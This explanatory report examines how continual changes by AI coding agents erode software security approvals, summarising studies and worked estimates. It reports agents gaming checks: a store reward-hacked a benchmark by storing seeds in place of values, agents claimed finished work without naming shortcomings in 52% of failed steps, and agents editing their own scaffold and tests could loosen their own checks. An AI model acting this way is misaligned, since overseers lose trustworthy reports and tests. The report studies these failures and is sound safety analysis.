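# Security of software that AI coding agents keep changing

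## How coding agents keep changing software, and why a security check expires

An AI coding agent is an AI system that plans programming work, edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction from a person. Software is agent-maintained when such agents continually make most of its changes. Organisations have usually decided whether software is safe to run by reviewing and testing one version, then approving it. The approval applies only to that version. Agents may replace that version within hours, and the people responsible then need another reason to believe the software is still secure.

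### From a request to a running program

A software project is stored in a repository, which keeps the project's files and their history. GitHub, a company that hosts repositories, defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files, saved with a unique identifier and a record of who made it and when. A branch is a parallel version of the repository in which someone can work without changing the live one. To bring that work into the live version, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch. Others can examine the proposal and then accept or reject it.

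GitHub also sells a coding agent, and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes how a job runs. Someone assigns the agent a task, such as fixing a reported bug. The agent searches the repository, writes a plan, edits files on a branch, runs the project's automated tests in a temporary environment and opens a pull request. A session can last at most 59 minutes. Customers can also set the agent to start automatically, either on a schedule or whenever someone reports a new issue.

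Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe the loop at the centre of such a job in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies. Error messages and failing tests go back into the text the model reads, and the model revises its work and tries again. The survey also grades agents from level 0 to level 5 by what a person still approves. At level 3, the agent runs commands itself while a person supervises the session. At level 4, the person sees only the finished outcome, such as a pull request or a deployed application. At level 5, the agent starts maintenance work on its own, and people set the policies and handle exceptions. The same product can work at several levels, depending on how its owner sets it up.

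After a change is merged, it goes through a build pipeline. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists the typical stages as build, test, package and deploy. In a NIST reference model, teams verify readiness and security as part of the release. A check that a change must pass before it is merged or deployed is called a gate.

Many gates look for vulnerabilities. NIST's glossary defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger. One way to find vulnerabilities is static analysis, in which a program scans source code for suspect patterns without running it. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran such scanners on files immediately before and after commits by AI tools. They counted a problem as new if it appeared only after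 the commit, on a line that the commit had changed. In one of their examples, from an open-source project called hysteria2, GitHub Copilot wrote a line that passed a command to the operating system through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. If any part of such a command comes from a user, an attacker can insert their own command. A later commit, also made with Copilot's help, changed the code to stop using the shell.

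Scanning a project's own files misses its dependencies, the packages of other people's code that it relies on. Agents also add dependencies, and they routinely call for packages that do not exist (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026, *Reality Is the Final Verifier*). Attackers register these invented names in advance.

### What it is that changes

The simplest case is an agent editing a product that people use. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes five months in which a team at OpenAI built and shipped software with no manually written code. The product had daily users inside the company and test users outside it, and InfoQ (2026) put its size at roughly a million lines. OpenAI's agent, Codex, wrote the application, the tests and the build pipeline configuration, so it produced part of the system that checked its own work.

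A product can also gain functions while it is in use, without anyone editing its code. Many agents accept outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for describing and calling them. Jha and colleagues note that such third-party tools can add new capabilities to any compatible agent. Customers of Copilot cloud agent, for example, can connect it to more data sources and tools, or give it "skills", which are instructions, scripts and resources for specialised tasks. The agent can then do things it could not do when the customer's security team approved it, and comparing two versions of GitHub's code would not show why.

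An agent may also edit its own scaffold, which is the program, prompts, tools and stored instructions around a model that make it an agent. GitHub Copilot does this in a mild form through Copilot Memory, a feature in public preview. The agent stores details that it has worked out about a repository and uses them in later sessions, so its behaviour next month depends partly on notes that no person wrote. Some experimental agents go much further and rewrite their own tools and code.

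### How fast it can go

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude to write it from scratch, without active human intervention. Each copy ran in an endless loop, claiming a task by writing a small text file, doing the work, merging in the other copies' changes and pushing its own. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000, and produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

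Liu, Widyasari and colleagues found 3,957 commits by Claude in the repository's history, with nearly 500,000 lines added within a few weeks. The two line counts measure different things, since a line that one agent adds and another later replaces still counts as added. If "a few weeks" means four, Claude made about 140 commits a day, each adding about 125 lines on average. A person reviewing them for eight hours a day, weekends included, would have had less than three and a half minutes for each.

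The only paragraph a human wrote in the documentation of Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler* is a warning that none of the code has been validated for correctness, with advice not to use it. Carlini meant the project as a test of what the model could do, so the figures show how fast agents can work but are little evidence of how fast companies ship. His account of the last stretch is relevant to maintenance, though. New features began frequently breaking existing ones, and he had to add an automated pipeline with stricter tests to prevent this.

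### What approving a fixed version takes for granted

Under the older practice, a team freezes a version of the software. Reviewers read the code, or its most important parts. Testers run the software in a setting that resembles real use to check that it meets the written requirements, and someone with authority approves it. Further changes wait for the next release, which goes through the same steps.

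A security check works if the software that runs is the software that the reviewers approved, if conditions in use continue to resemble those of the test, and if the written requirements capture what the responsible people want. It also relies on developers to fill in much of what the requirements leave out, which human developers can do because they know the organisation and have a sense of what a reasonable system looks like. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can count on agents to do the same, and that gaps in the requirements matter more with agents, because agents try out candidate programs against a fixed test far faster than any person could.

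None of these assumptions was ever strictly true, and software engineers have worried about them for decades. They were easier to tolerate when releases came months apart and someone had time to notice that one had failed.

### The two gaps

Krentsel and colleagues, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, put the assumptions into a notation. A developer or an agent keeps revising an implementation *P*, meaning the code and its configuration, until an evaluator *E* accepts it. The evaluator may be a test suite, a code review, a static analyser, a mathematical proof or some mixture of them. It judges *P* against the written requirements *R*, and it does so under an environment model *M*: the workload, hardware, kinds of failure and other conditions that the test assumes. (The word "model" here has nothing to do with language models.) Acceptance is then

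*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass.

This formula leaves out *I*, what the responsible people intend, and *W*, the real world in which the software will run. *R* is a partial record of *I*, and *M* is a simplified picture of *W*. The difference between *R* and *I* is the requirement gap, and the difference between *M* and *W* is the model gap. An evaluator that works only from *R* and *M* cannot measure either gap.

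An evaluator can also wrongly pass a program that violates *R* under conditions that *M* includes. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. They separate it from the requirement gap and the model gap because a sound proof can close it for a fixed *R* and *M*. The proof would not narrow the other two gaps.

The running example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a key and returns it on request. It comes from *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026), which describes Jitskit, a set of cooperating agents that writes a complete store to order, measures it and rewrites it to make it faster. The test data came from YCSB, a benchmark that generates artificial values. After about a dozen rounds without progress, Jitskit reported a roughly sixfold jump in throughput, and the store passed the correctness tests. A human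 reviewer, surprised by the gain, read the code and found a pseudo-random generator in the part that was supposed to look up values.

The benchmark computed each value from the key and a small seed by a fixed rule. The agent's program stored only the seed, 16 bytes per key, and recomputed the value for each request, so it returned the correct bytes. A sample specification in the same paper has 250 million keys, 100-byte values and a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The values alone would fill 25 gigabytes, while the seeds would take 4. Real customer data follow no such rule, so the store could not have returned them.

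Both gaps were present. *R* did not state that a store must keep whatever values its clients supply, a requirement few people would think to write down ("certainly we didn't!", Krentsel and colleagues add). *M* contained only predictable values. Fixing one gap would not have fixed the other. The Berkeley group calls the outcome reward hacking, which requires no intent to deceive. The search settles on a program because the program scores well by exploiting a gap.

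The case is limited evidence. The same four researchers head both papers, the store was a research prototype, and a person caught the trick before anyone relied on it. Perhaps the most useful detail for security work is that the reviewer looked because the gain was suspiciously large. A change that quietly weakened an access check would have produced no such signal.

### Three ways for an approval to lapse

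The key-value store should never have passed, so its approval was a false acceptance, in Krentsel and colleagues' term. An approval can also be correct when given but become wrong later.

The most obvious reason a security check expires is that the code changes. A pass for *P* is no evidence about the next version, and new features added by Carlini's agents sometimes broke old ones. Because *P* includes configuration, connecting a new tool to a running product also counts as a change. This problem is the easiest to address, since an automated evaluator can run again on every commit. But the new result is only as good as the evaluator, and in OpenAI's experiment the agent wrote the tests. A similar problem arises when an agent edits its own scaffold. In the Berkeley group's account, the scaffold's task descriptions serve as the working *R*, the tools and permissions it exposes determine the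 working *M*, and the tests it runs implement *E*. By editing these, the agent can alter what all its later changes have to satisfy.

A program's surroundings change as well. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program for a graphics processor that passes its tests and runs correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it, and then fails. The program itself has not changed, *E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass is still true, and running the test again will give the same result unless someone has updated *M*. Attackers are part of the surroundings too, so a new method of attack or a newly published flaw in a dependency can make a program unsafe even if nobody changes its code.

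Finally, people change their minds about what they want because of new regulations or products, or find out what they want by watching the software run. For example, they may not realise that a person should approve large refunds until an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. In these cases too, the old test still passes, even though it doesn't check the new requirement.

A pipeline that reruns its tests on every commit therefore deals with changes to the code but can miss the other two causes. Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the first, in which people use evidence from the deployed software to revise *R*, *M* or *E*. They also want each approval to come with a written record of its assumptions, scope, owners and the conditions that would invalidate it, which would at least let an operator see when the approval has expired. They argue for this approach using example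 cases and have not measured how many failures it would prevent.

### Where the gaps do close

The claim that nobody can certify that the gaps are closed applies to open and changing systems, and Krentsel and colleagues allow exceptions. One example is an 8-bit adder, a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255. If the correct sum is all that anyone wants from it, *R* can express the whole intention, which is to output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 256) for every pair of inputs *x* and *y*. *M* can cover all 65,536 possible input pairs, together with the rules of Boolean logic. Both gaps then close, so an approval on those terms does not need to expire.

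It covers only that property. Timing, power consumption, heat tolerance and behaviour under faults would each require additions to *R* and *M*, and those additions could have gaps too. This is a serious restriction for security because attackers can use any property the specification left out. For example, a chip that computes every answer correctly can still leak a secret key through the power it draws.

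Maintenance has one advantage over writing software from scratch because an earlier version exists. When people ask an agent to make code faster without changing what it does, the old version reflects many decisions about edge cases that nobody wrote down, and requiring the new version to behave the same way narrows the requirement gap. But testing compares the two versions only on the cases someone runs. If no test stores a 4-megabyte value, nobody has checked what the new version does with one. The old version may also have had flaws, and a new feature has no old behaviour to compare against.

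## Estimating how security changes as edits accumulate

Software engineers were studying how continual change affects programs decades before agents began making the changes. From 1974, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady formulated a series of "laws of software evolution" after examining successive releases of a large IBM operating system. Lehman later limited the laws to programs that take part in some real-world activity, such as running a payroll. This excludes programs with an exact specification, like the 8-bit adder, which can be correct and stay correct. A payroll program has to keep adapting or it becomes less useful, and its complexity grows as it adapts unless someone works to reduce it.

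Under another of the laws, the amount added per release tends to stay about the same, because the people who build and use a system have to stay familiar with it, and growth that outruns their understanding causes trouble. Coding agents weaken this limit because they can add code that nobody on the team has read. The laws are generalisations from human teams and do not mention security, but the condition in the law about complexity also applies here, in that whether a codebase becomes less secure depends on how fast changes add flaws and how fast people and tools remove them.

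### Counting the flaws present at any time

Little's law, a theorem about queues that John Little proved in 1961, connects the two rates. The average number of customers in a shop equals the number who arrive per minute multiplied by the average number of minutes each one stays. For flaws in a codebase it becomes

standing flaws = flaws introduced per week × average weeks to removal.

Suppose a team merges 150 changes a week, 1% of them introduce a serious flaw, and each flaw stays in the code for an average of eight weeks. The team then adds an average of 1.5 serious flaws a week, and the code contains about 12 at any time. These inputs are illustrative, and no study reports all three.

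| Changes a week | Share adding a serious flaw | Average weeks to removal | Standing flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1% | 8 | 12 |
| 300 | 1% | 8 | 24 |
| 300 | 1% | 4 | 12 |
| 300 | 0.5% | 8 | 12 |

Doubling the pace of changes doubles the average number of flaws in the code, unless flaws are removed in half the time or each change becomes half as likely to add one. This relationship holds for long-run averages, whether flaws arrive evenly or in bursts, but only once the total has levelled off, which takes time in a new codebase. If some flaws are never removed, the average time to removal is infinite and the total keeps rising.

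Repair times can also vary widely around an average of eight weeks. If the team removes nine in every ten flaws after one week and the remaining one after 71 weeks, the average is still eight weeks, but nearly 11 of the 12 standing flaws are the slow-to-fix kind. Halving the time for the quick repairs would reduce the total by less than one flaw.

A flaw's lifetime starts when it enters the code, which may be long before anyone knows about it. GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) estimated that a vulnerability in open-source software typically goes undisclosed for 218 weeks, and that producing a fix takes another 4.4 weeks. If the example team's flaws lasted that long instead of eight weeks, it would have more than 330 standing flaws. GitHub warned that its method probably overstates the delay, and the figures predate AI-assisted repair of published vulnerabilities. Still, a team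 that measures only the time from bug report to fix may miss most of the time a flaw spends in the code.

### How often a change adds a flaw

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu and colleagues measured the inflow of new issues across 302,579 commits with explicit traces of one of five AI tools. The commits came from 6,299 public repositories with at least 100 stars. They scanned Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files before and after each commit, then looked for every new issue in the project's latest version.

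Between 7.5% and 14.8% of each tool's commits introduced at least one issue. Most of the issues (89.3%) were "code smells", patterns such as an unused variable that make code harder to maintain but have little to do with security. Another 4.7%, or 22,687, were security issues. These came from 5,142 commits in 1,643 repositories, so about 1.7% of all commits introduced a security issue, and those that did introduced 4.4 on average. For example, GitHub Copilot added code to a Microsoft project called data-formulator that put a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query. Anyone who controlled that name could have added their own database commands. The code remained for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

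*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) reports a figure that sounds far more comforting. The study examined 4,762 pull requests that agents had opened in popular Python projects and that maintainers had accepted or rejected without comment or discussion. Scans of each project before and after showed that 98.53% of the pull requests left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged.

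The two results hardly conflict. Commits and pull requests are different units, but in both studies the security count changed in fewer than 2% of them. At 150 changes a week, a rate of 1.5% still means that more than two a week alter the count. In a net count, fixes also offset new weaknesses. Among the accepted requests from OpenAI's Codex, 1.21% introduced the most common type of weakness and 1.10% fixed an instance of it. The remaining 1.47% of pull requests, about 70, include some that made the project safer.

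Neither study compares agents with people, but *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares five agents with human authors working in some of the same repositories between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for security smells, such as a password written into the code. The search found smells in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, though only 241 of its pull requests were scanned, and its typical pull request was more than nine times as long as a human one.

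Kraishan also followed merged changes for 90 days. Maintainers reverted (undid) 6.1% of Codex's changes, 11.5% of humans' and 14.5% of those from the agent Devin. This part of the study tracked reverts and further edits but did not check whether the security smells remained. Maintainers have no reason to revert a working change if they haven't noticed its weakness.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in almost 18,000 recorded sessions between open-source developers and their agents. It used Semgrep, the scanner that Liu and colleagues and Hasan and colleagues had also used for security. Commits introduced 0.47 security findings per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing, and 0.12 when people wrote everything. In all three cases, commits introduced more findings than they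 fixed.

Several differences between the studies could explain why they disagree. Kraishan counted requests that contained at least one smell, and most of the agents' requests came from Codex. Baumann and colleagues counted findings per line in 2026, mainly in code from Claude Code, which also did worse than people in Kraishan's data. The developers they studied had chosen to have their sessions recorded and may not be typical. People also give agents different tasks from the ones they do themselves. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that agents write either more secure or less secure code than people do.

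Comparisons of ordinary bugs slightly favour agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs, and found slightly fewer such changes in agents' pull requests than in people's. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no broad decline in code quality after projects adopted AI. But tracing back from a fix only works for bugs that someone has noticed. If security flaws stay hidden for years, such counts still miss most of those that agents added in 2025.

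### How long flaws stay

Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still present in the latest version of the project. This share covers all types of issue, and they do not report one for security alone. Among issues less than three months old, 21.3% survived, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers removed issues at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones should remain. The near-equal shares suggest that most issues either go quickly or stay for a long time, in which case a short typical repair time is a poor guide to the total. This inference is tentative because the age groups come from different mixes of projects and tools. The study also counts an issue as gone if someone deletes the whole file.

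If 22.7% of the example team's serious flaws also stayed indefinitely, about 18 would pile up each year on top of those awaiting repair.

Liu and colleagues also compared the number of issues that AI commits added with the number they fixed. The commits fixed slightly more code smells than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. This is evidence that the agents left some of their own security issues unfixed, but it doesn't show that the projects became less secure, because the comparison leaves out everything that people fixed in their own commits.

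### Flaws that lead to more flaws

The worked example assumes that the flaws already in a codebase don't affect how many new ones are added, which may be too optimistic. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) chose 20 places in real C and C++ projects where programmers had once made a memory error that an attacker could trigger. They removed the code there and asked agents to rewrite it. Each agent did the task in two versions of the project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure.

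With insecure code nearby, the share of attempts that compiled and withstood the known attack fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. In a separate test, agents wrote new web applications beside insecure ones that they had no need to consult. The share of correct and secure programs was only 3.4 points lower than when there were no existing applications nearby. Telling the agents to be careful reduced the copying of insecure code but did not stop it. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so ignorance is not the main explanation for the copying.

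A small extension of the example shows what copying could do. Let *a* be the flaws that arrive each week from other causes, *b* the number of copies that each standing flaw leads to per week, and *W* the average weeks to removal. When the total *L* has settled, Little's law gives *L* = (*a* + *bL*)*W*, and therefore

*L* = *aW* / (1 − *bW*).

With *a* = 1.5 and *W* = 8 as before, and one copy per flaw every 20 weeks (*b* = 0.05), the total is 20 instead of 12. Doubling the pace of changes doubles both *a* and *b* and raises the total to 120. If the average flaw leads to one copy before its removal, *bW* reaches 1 and the total keeps growing. Nobody has measured *b* in a working codebase, and Sun and colleagues tested only a single piece of new code at a time. Still, the formula gives a reason to remove old flaws before raising the pace. Secure examples also helped the agents, so repairing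 a flaw may both prevent copies of it and help agents write secure code.

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, June 2025) followed repeated edits over more rounds. The experiment started with ten secure pieces of C and Java code and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row under four styles of instruction. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. Over the whole experiment, requests for new features produced 158 vulnerabilities, compared with 38 from requests for better security. The result is now historical, because GPT-4o is several generations old and received only its own previous code and another request, without tests, scanner reports or a reviewer.

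The more recent *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studies the same question in infrastructure code, the files that programs use to set up servers and permissions. It follows 5,968 sequences of AI repair and finds that 13.8% lost some security protection. Leaving out ambiguous cases lowers the figure to 3.3%, so the choice of counting rule changes the result about fourfold. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 37.6%, which measures growth in the number of vulnerabilities rather than a share of sequences. Release tests that block regressions would also catch some of these losses.

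### What long chains of changes do to structure and function

In two benchmarks from 2026, agents keep building on their own code. Neither measures security, but both are relevant to Lehman and Belady's claim about complexity and to whether software keeps working as changes accumulate.

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, wrote 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in all. At each checkpoint the agent receives new requirements and must extend the program it wrote earlier. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best one passed all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. To track structure, they gave each function a weight:

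weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code),

where cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the function. "Structural erosion" is the share of a program's total weight that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, against 53% of 473 human-written repositories over their histories. In one run the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Instructions to write cleaner code lowered erosion at the start but generally did not slow its growth.

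The comparison with people is rough, because a checkpoint in a small new program and a commit in an established project are different amounts of work. The evidence linking code structure to security is weaker still. Shukla and colleagues found that vulnerabilities rose with complexity (a correlation of 0.64), but they studied short samples revised by an old model. A reviewer could plausibly overlook a missing check more easily in a 240-line function, but SlopCodeBench doesn't test this.

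*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses larger tasks. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, with a budget of two to four hours per step. In one, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it for successive versions of the language. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine frontier models, completed every step of a task in 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the tasks were not solved by any model. Agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a success and 14.1% of those that followed a failure. Part of that gap would appear even if no error carried forward, because failures are more common on hard tasks and with weaker models. Zeng and colleagues leave the experiment that would separate these causes to future work.

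They found that in 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it had finished and named no shortcoming. If an agent's report is poor evidence that a feature works, it is probably no better as evidence that an edit did not weaken security.

### Errors in the counts

Most of the security figures above come from scanners that look for suspicious patterns in code, and a missing check leaves no such pattern. Suppose an agent rewrites a page that shows invoices and drops the line confirming that the invoice belongs to the person requesting it. The remaining code may look ordinary, and a scanner can pass it even though any customer can now read every other customer's invoices. Flaws that arise from the interaction of two components, each harmless alone, are also hard to find this way.

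Scanners also raise false alarms. Liu and colleagues checked 99 reported issues by hand and judged 85.9% of them real, but the sample covered all types of issue, so the share for security could be quite different. They also report that their method found 100% of the real issues in the sample. This figure does not measure missed flaws, because the sample held only issues that the scanners had reported. One rule accounts for 38% of their security count. It flags code that builds a file path in a way that might let an attacker reach other files, and whether an attacker can do so depends on where the path comes from. An early version of Kraishan's detector matched harmless import statements, which inflated the count for the same class of flaw about 150-fold.

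Estimates also depend on identifying who wrote the code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. They found 28,154 commits under Claude Code's own account name, but at least 850,157 when they also counted the signatures it leaves in commit messages. Which agents researchers find also depends on whether they search commits or pull requests. Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests but left only 843 commits that the search could identify, while Claude Code appeared in 5,137 pull requests. So the pull-request studies by Hasan and colleagues and by Kraishan mostly describe Codex, which is not among the five tools whose commits Liu and colleagues scanned.

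Hidden AI use also contaminates the human comparison group, because a study will count an agent's work as human if a developer commits it under their own name. Liu and colleagues left out a human baseline for this reason, so readers cannot tell from their 1.7% whether the agents did worse than the same developers would have done alone. Baumann and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their logs record whether the person or the agent wrote each line, but the logs cover only developers who agreed to the logging.

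Finally, the agents themselves change, so a vulnerability rate measured on last year's model may be too high or too low for this year's, and the error may differ by type of flaw. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) finds that newer models improve on many types of vulnerability and get worse on a few. Log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in a system's records, stayed near the maximum rate in every model family.

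### Measuring the trend in one codebase

A team can avoid some of these problems by comparing its codebase with its own past. It needs to use the same scanner and rules for every version, and to rescan old versions when the rules change. Otherwise, old flaws that a new rule detects will look new. For each confirmed serious flaw, the team records when it entered the code, which the version history can often show, and when it was removed. If an average of 1.5 such flaws enter the code each week and one is removed, the total grows by 26 a year.

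Averaging the time to removal over repaired flaws can give the wrong figure because it leaves out open flaws, which are often the oldest. If the number of open flaws is fairly steady, Little's law gives the average time to removal as that number divided by the arrival rate. With 30 known flaws open and 1.5 arriving a week, the average is 20 weeks, even if the repair records give a different figure. Flaws per thousand lines can fall while the total rises, so it helps to track both. If a codebase doubles in size while its flaws go from 12 to 18, the density falls by a quarter, but an attacker has six more flaws to choose from.

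If serious flaws arrive independently at an average of 1.5 a week, an eight-week count will average 12 but fall outside 8 to 16 about one time in five. A team therefore can't tell from two months of data whether a new agent has raised the rate by a third. Counting less serious findings as well reveals a change sooner, if they rise and fall with the serious ones.

None of this measures what the scanner misses. To estimate that, a team can plant flaws in a private copy of its code and run the scanner on it, much as Kraishan tested the detectors on changes with planted defects. If the team plants 20 flaws and the scanner reports 8, the scanner finds about 40% of flaws of that sort, so 10 genuine findings in the real code suggest a total of about 25 flaws. The estimate covers only flaws like the planted ones, and people tend to plant the kinds they already know.

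## Naming who answers for each change

A team that knows how many serious flaws its software contains still has to decide who will fix them and who will explain them to any customers they harm. When people write the code, the obvious candidates are the developer who wrote the change and the colleague who reviewed it, because both read the code before it went live and can usually explain it. If an agent wrote the change and the reviewer only glanced at the test results, perhaps nobody can explain it.

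### Authority without understanding

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) distinguishes between authority and capacity, which used to go together. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises their right to make it, and capacity if they can work out, in the time available, what the change does and how it might fail. A responsibility vacuum exists when a change takes effect and nobody has both.

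Suppose agents submit 150 changes a week and the only reviewer has time to understand 60. The reviewer still has to approve or reject all 150, so at least 90 decisions rest on something else, usually passing results from automated tests. Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. They argue that adding automated checks makes it worse, because a reviewer short of time looks at the results instead of the code. Their argument is conceptual and they have no data. The extra checks may also make the software safer by catching flaws that a hurried reader would miss, but they don't make anyone better able to explain the change afterwards.

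One participant interviewed in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) understood the expected output but not all of the code. They accepted it and ran the tests. Another accepted code because doing the work themselves would have taken too long.

Romanchuk and Bondar propose making people responsible for batches of changes or whole systems instead of single changes. This would move responsibility to whoever sets the agents' goal, grants their permissions, defines the checks and can stop the process. There are far fewer of these decisions than code changes, so a person can understand them all, even if some risky changes still need a human reader. In *The Agentic SDLC*, Anderson (2026) expects a similar shift at the insurer GEICO and elsewhere. Security staff would set policy and handle exceptions, and people would keep final accountability.

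### Assigning the owners

Four kinds of thing need an owner.

| Needs an owner | The owner decides | The owner must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Its goals and security requirements | Take it offline or restore an earlier version |
| Agent | Its instructions, tools and permissions | Revoke its access and end its sessions |
| Gate | What it checks and what an approval means | Block one change or all changes |
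| Accepted risk | Whether to run with a known weakness, and until when | Order the repair or withdraw the acceptance |

1. List the running services, then every account that can change them, including the agents' accounts. Anderson recommends registering each agent under its own identity, with defined permissions and an expiry date.
2. Name one person and a deputy for each entry. If the owner is a whole team, each member can assume that someone else is dealing with a problem.
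3. Check authority and capacity. An agent's owner who cannot list the repositories it can write to is not yet its owner in any useful sense.
4. Have each owner use the stop control once, in a drill.
5. For each gate, write down what an approver confirms. "The tests passed" and "I read the code that controls access" are different promises.
6. For each accepted risk, record the weakness, the reason, any conditions and an end date.
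7. Set the pipeline to refuse changes from an agent that has no current owner, and to block releases that depend on an expired risk acceptance.

In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles, but whoever instructed the agent should not be the only approver. GitHub enforces a version of this rule. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of four coding agents' documentation, found that the person who asks Copilot cloud agent for a pull request cannot approve it.

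The case for these steps is based on reasoning. Farrag and Saber studied documents, not incidents, so their work cannot show whether clearer ownership leads to fewer flaws or faster repairs.

### One change, three agents, one approval

Ana owns a retailer's invoicing service, Ben owns its coding agents and Chloe owns the merge gate. Ana asks for the invoice page to load in under a second. A planning agent divides up the work and tells a coding agent to fetch each invoice with a single database query. The coding agent writes a faster query but drops the condition that the invoice must belong to the customer who is logged in. A reviewing agent runs the tests, and they pass because every test fetches the customer's own invoice. David sees the passing tests and the reviewing agent's favourable report, and approves the change. Two weeks later, a customer changes the invoice number in the page's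 address and reads someone else's invoice.

Ana answers for the service, so she has to take the page offline, get it repaired and make sure the affected customers hear about it. She also answers for the goal, which mentioned speed but left out the access rule. Chloe answers for the gate, which had no test in which one customer requests another's invoice. Ben has to explain why none of the three agents had instructions to check access on the finished page.

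David's responsibility depends on what his approval meant. If the gate's written definition required him to read any code that controls access, he confirmed a check he had not done. If it required only that the tests pass, he did his job, and the weakness is in Chloe's definition.

Suppose Ana had also accepted, until the end of March, the risk of having no automated tests for access between customers, on the condition that a person would read every change to the login code. That condition didn't cover the invoice page, so she had accepted a larger risk than she realised. The entry in the risk register at least lets the company see this and correct it. Without named owners, reviewers would probably hold David responsible after the incident, because his is the only human name on the change.

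### When each agent does only its own part

Each of the three agents did roughly what it was told, and none had the job of checking that the finished page was safe. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of failure experimentally by comparing a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed at most 14 treatments. Because 28 patients had sepsis, no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose how far to miss each.

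Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another.

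In the transcripts of the sepsis runs, teams were less likely to test the assembled program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to attempt a fix when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies. These three behaviours may explain most of the gap, as they accounted for 84% of it in the statistical analysis. A Claude model labelled the transcripts knowing how each run had turned out, which could have biased the labels, although it had to support them with quotations. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

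Two measures helped. One was a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for making the whole system meet the safety goal and allowed to edit any file. The other was a safety specification, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with every coder. The table shows the average gains across the five models in the sepsis task.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points |
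|---|---|
| Safety lead and specification | 32 |
| Safety lead | 26 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 |
| Safety specification | 15 |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) |

Only the combination was reliable across models in the sepsis task, and even it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points behind a single agent in the recommender task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help in either task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety failed in the sepsis task, as did requiring coders to report concerns to the project manager. These results give some support for naming one owner instead of making everyone responsible.

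The experiments used only Claude models and did not test software security. The safety lead was also an agent, so a company that uses an agent in that role still needs a person to answer for it. The retailer could tell its reviewing agent to test the whole page, let it repair any file, and give it a written rule that customers may see only their own invoices. Such wide access is risky because an attacker who took control of the agent would have it too.

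### Who should bear the loss

The retailer can choose its own owners, but it cannot decide alone how much of the loss should fall on other people and companies.

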